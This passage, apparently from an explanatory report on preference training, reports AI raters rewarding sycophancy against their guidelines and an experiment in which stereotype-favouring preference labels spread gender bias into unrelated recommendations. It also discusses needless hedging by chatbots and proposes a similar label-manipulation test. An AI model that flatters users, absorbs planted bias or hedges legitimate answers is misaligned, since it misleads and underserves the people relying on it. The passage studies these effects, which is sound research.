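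The result may not carry over to human raters, because the raters were fairly small AI models and people might follow a constitution better or worse. With 89 overlapping criteria, a positive weight on sycophancy might partly reflect another quality that sycophantic answers shared. Each model also ranked its own set of answers, so differences between the models may not come only from how they interpreted the constitution.

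Even so, the finding weakens any attempt to explain hedging from guidelines alone. If a rater can read a clear principle and choose against it, a guideline that discourages needless hedging or requests neutrality doesn't prove that raters followed it, so the developer has to check their choices. Gaebler and colleagues report no weight for hedging, though their method could produce one. Their measure of helpfulness wouldn't, because they told the grading model not to lower the score for warnings, hedges or added caveats.

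The researchers corrected the unwanted reward for sycophancy without collecting new rankings. They subtracted points for sycophancy, used the adjusted reward model to choose the best answer to each question, and trained the chatbots on those answers. The trained chatbots' ratings of a piece of writing depended much less on whether users said they liked or disliked it. The improvement carried over to arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

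In another experiment, the researchers altered the preference labels. The models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed a growing share of the labels to favor the job that matched the stereotype for the person's gender. As the share rose, chatbots trained with standard reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, including for films, which were not part of the training. Chatbots trained with the 89 criteria changed little, because the criteria recorded whether gender had affected an answer but not which gender it favored.

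This shows that a bias in preference data can reach a chatbot and spread to a different subject. Caution would have to spread in the same way to get from safety requests to moral advice. Researchers could use the same design to test hedging: change a known share of labels to favor the both-sides answer on political questions, train a chatbot on all the labels, and then ask it about the friend and the till.
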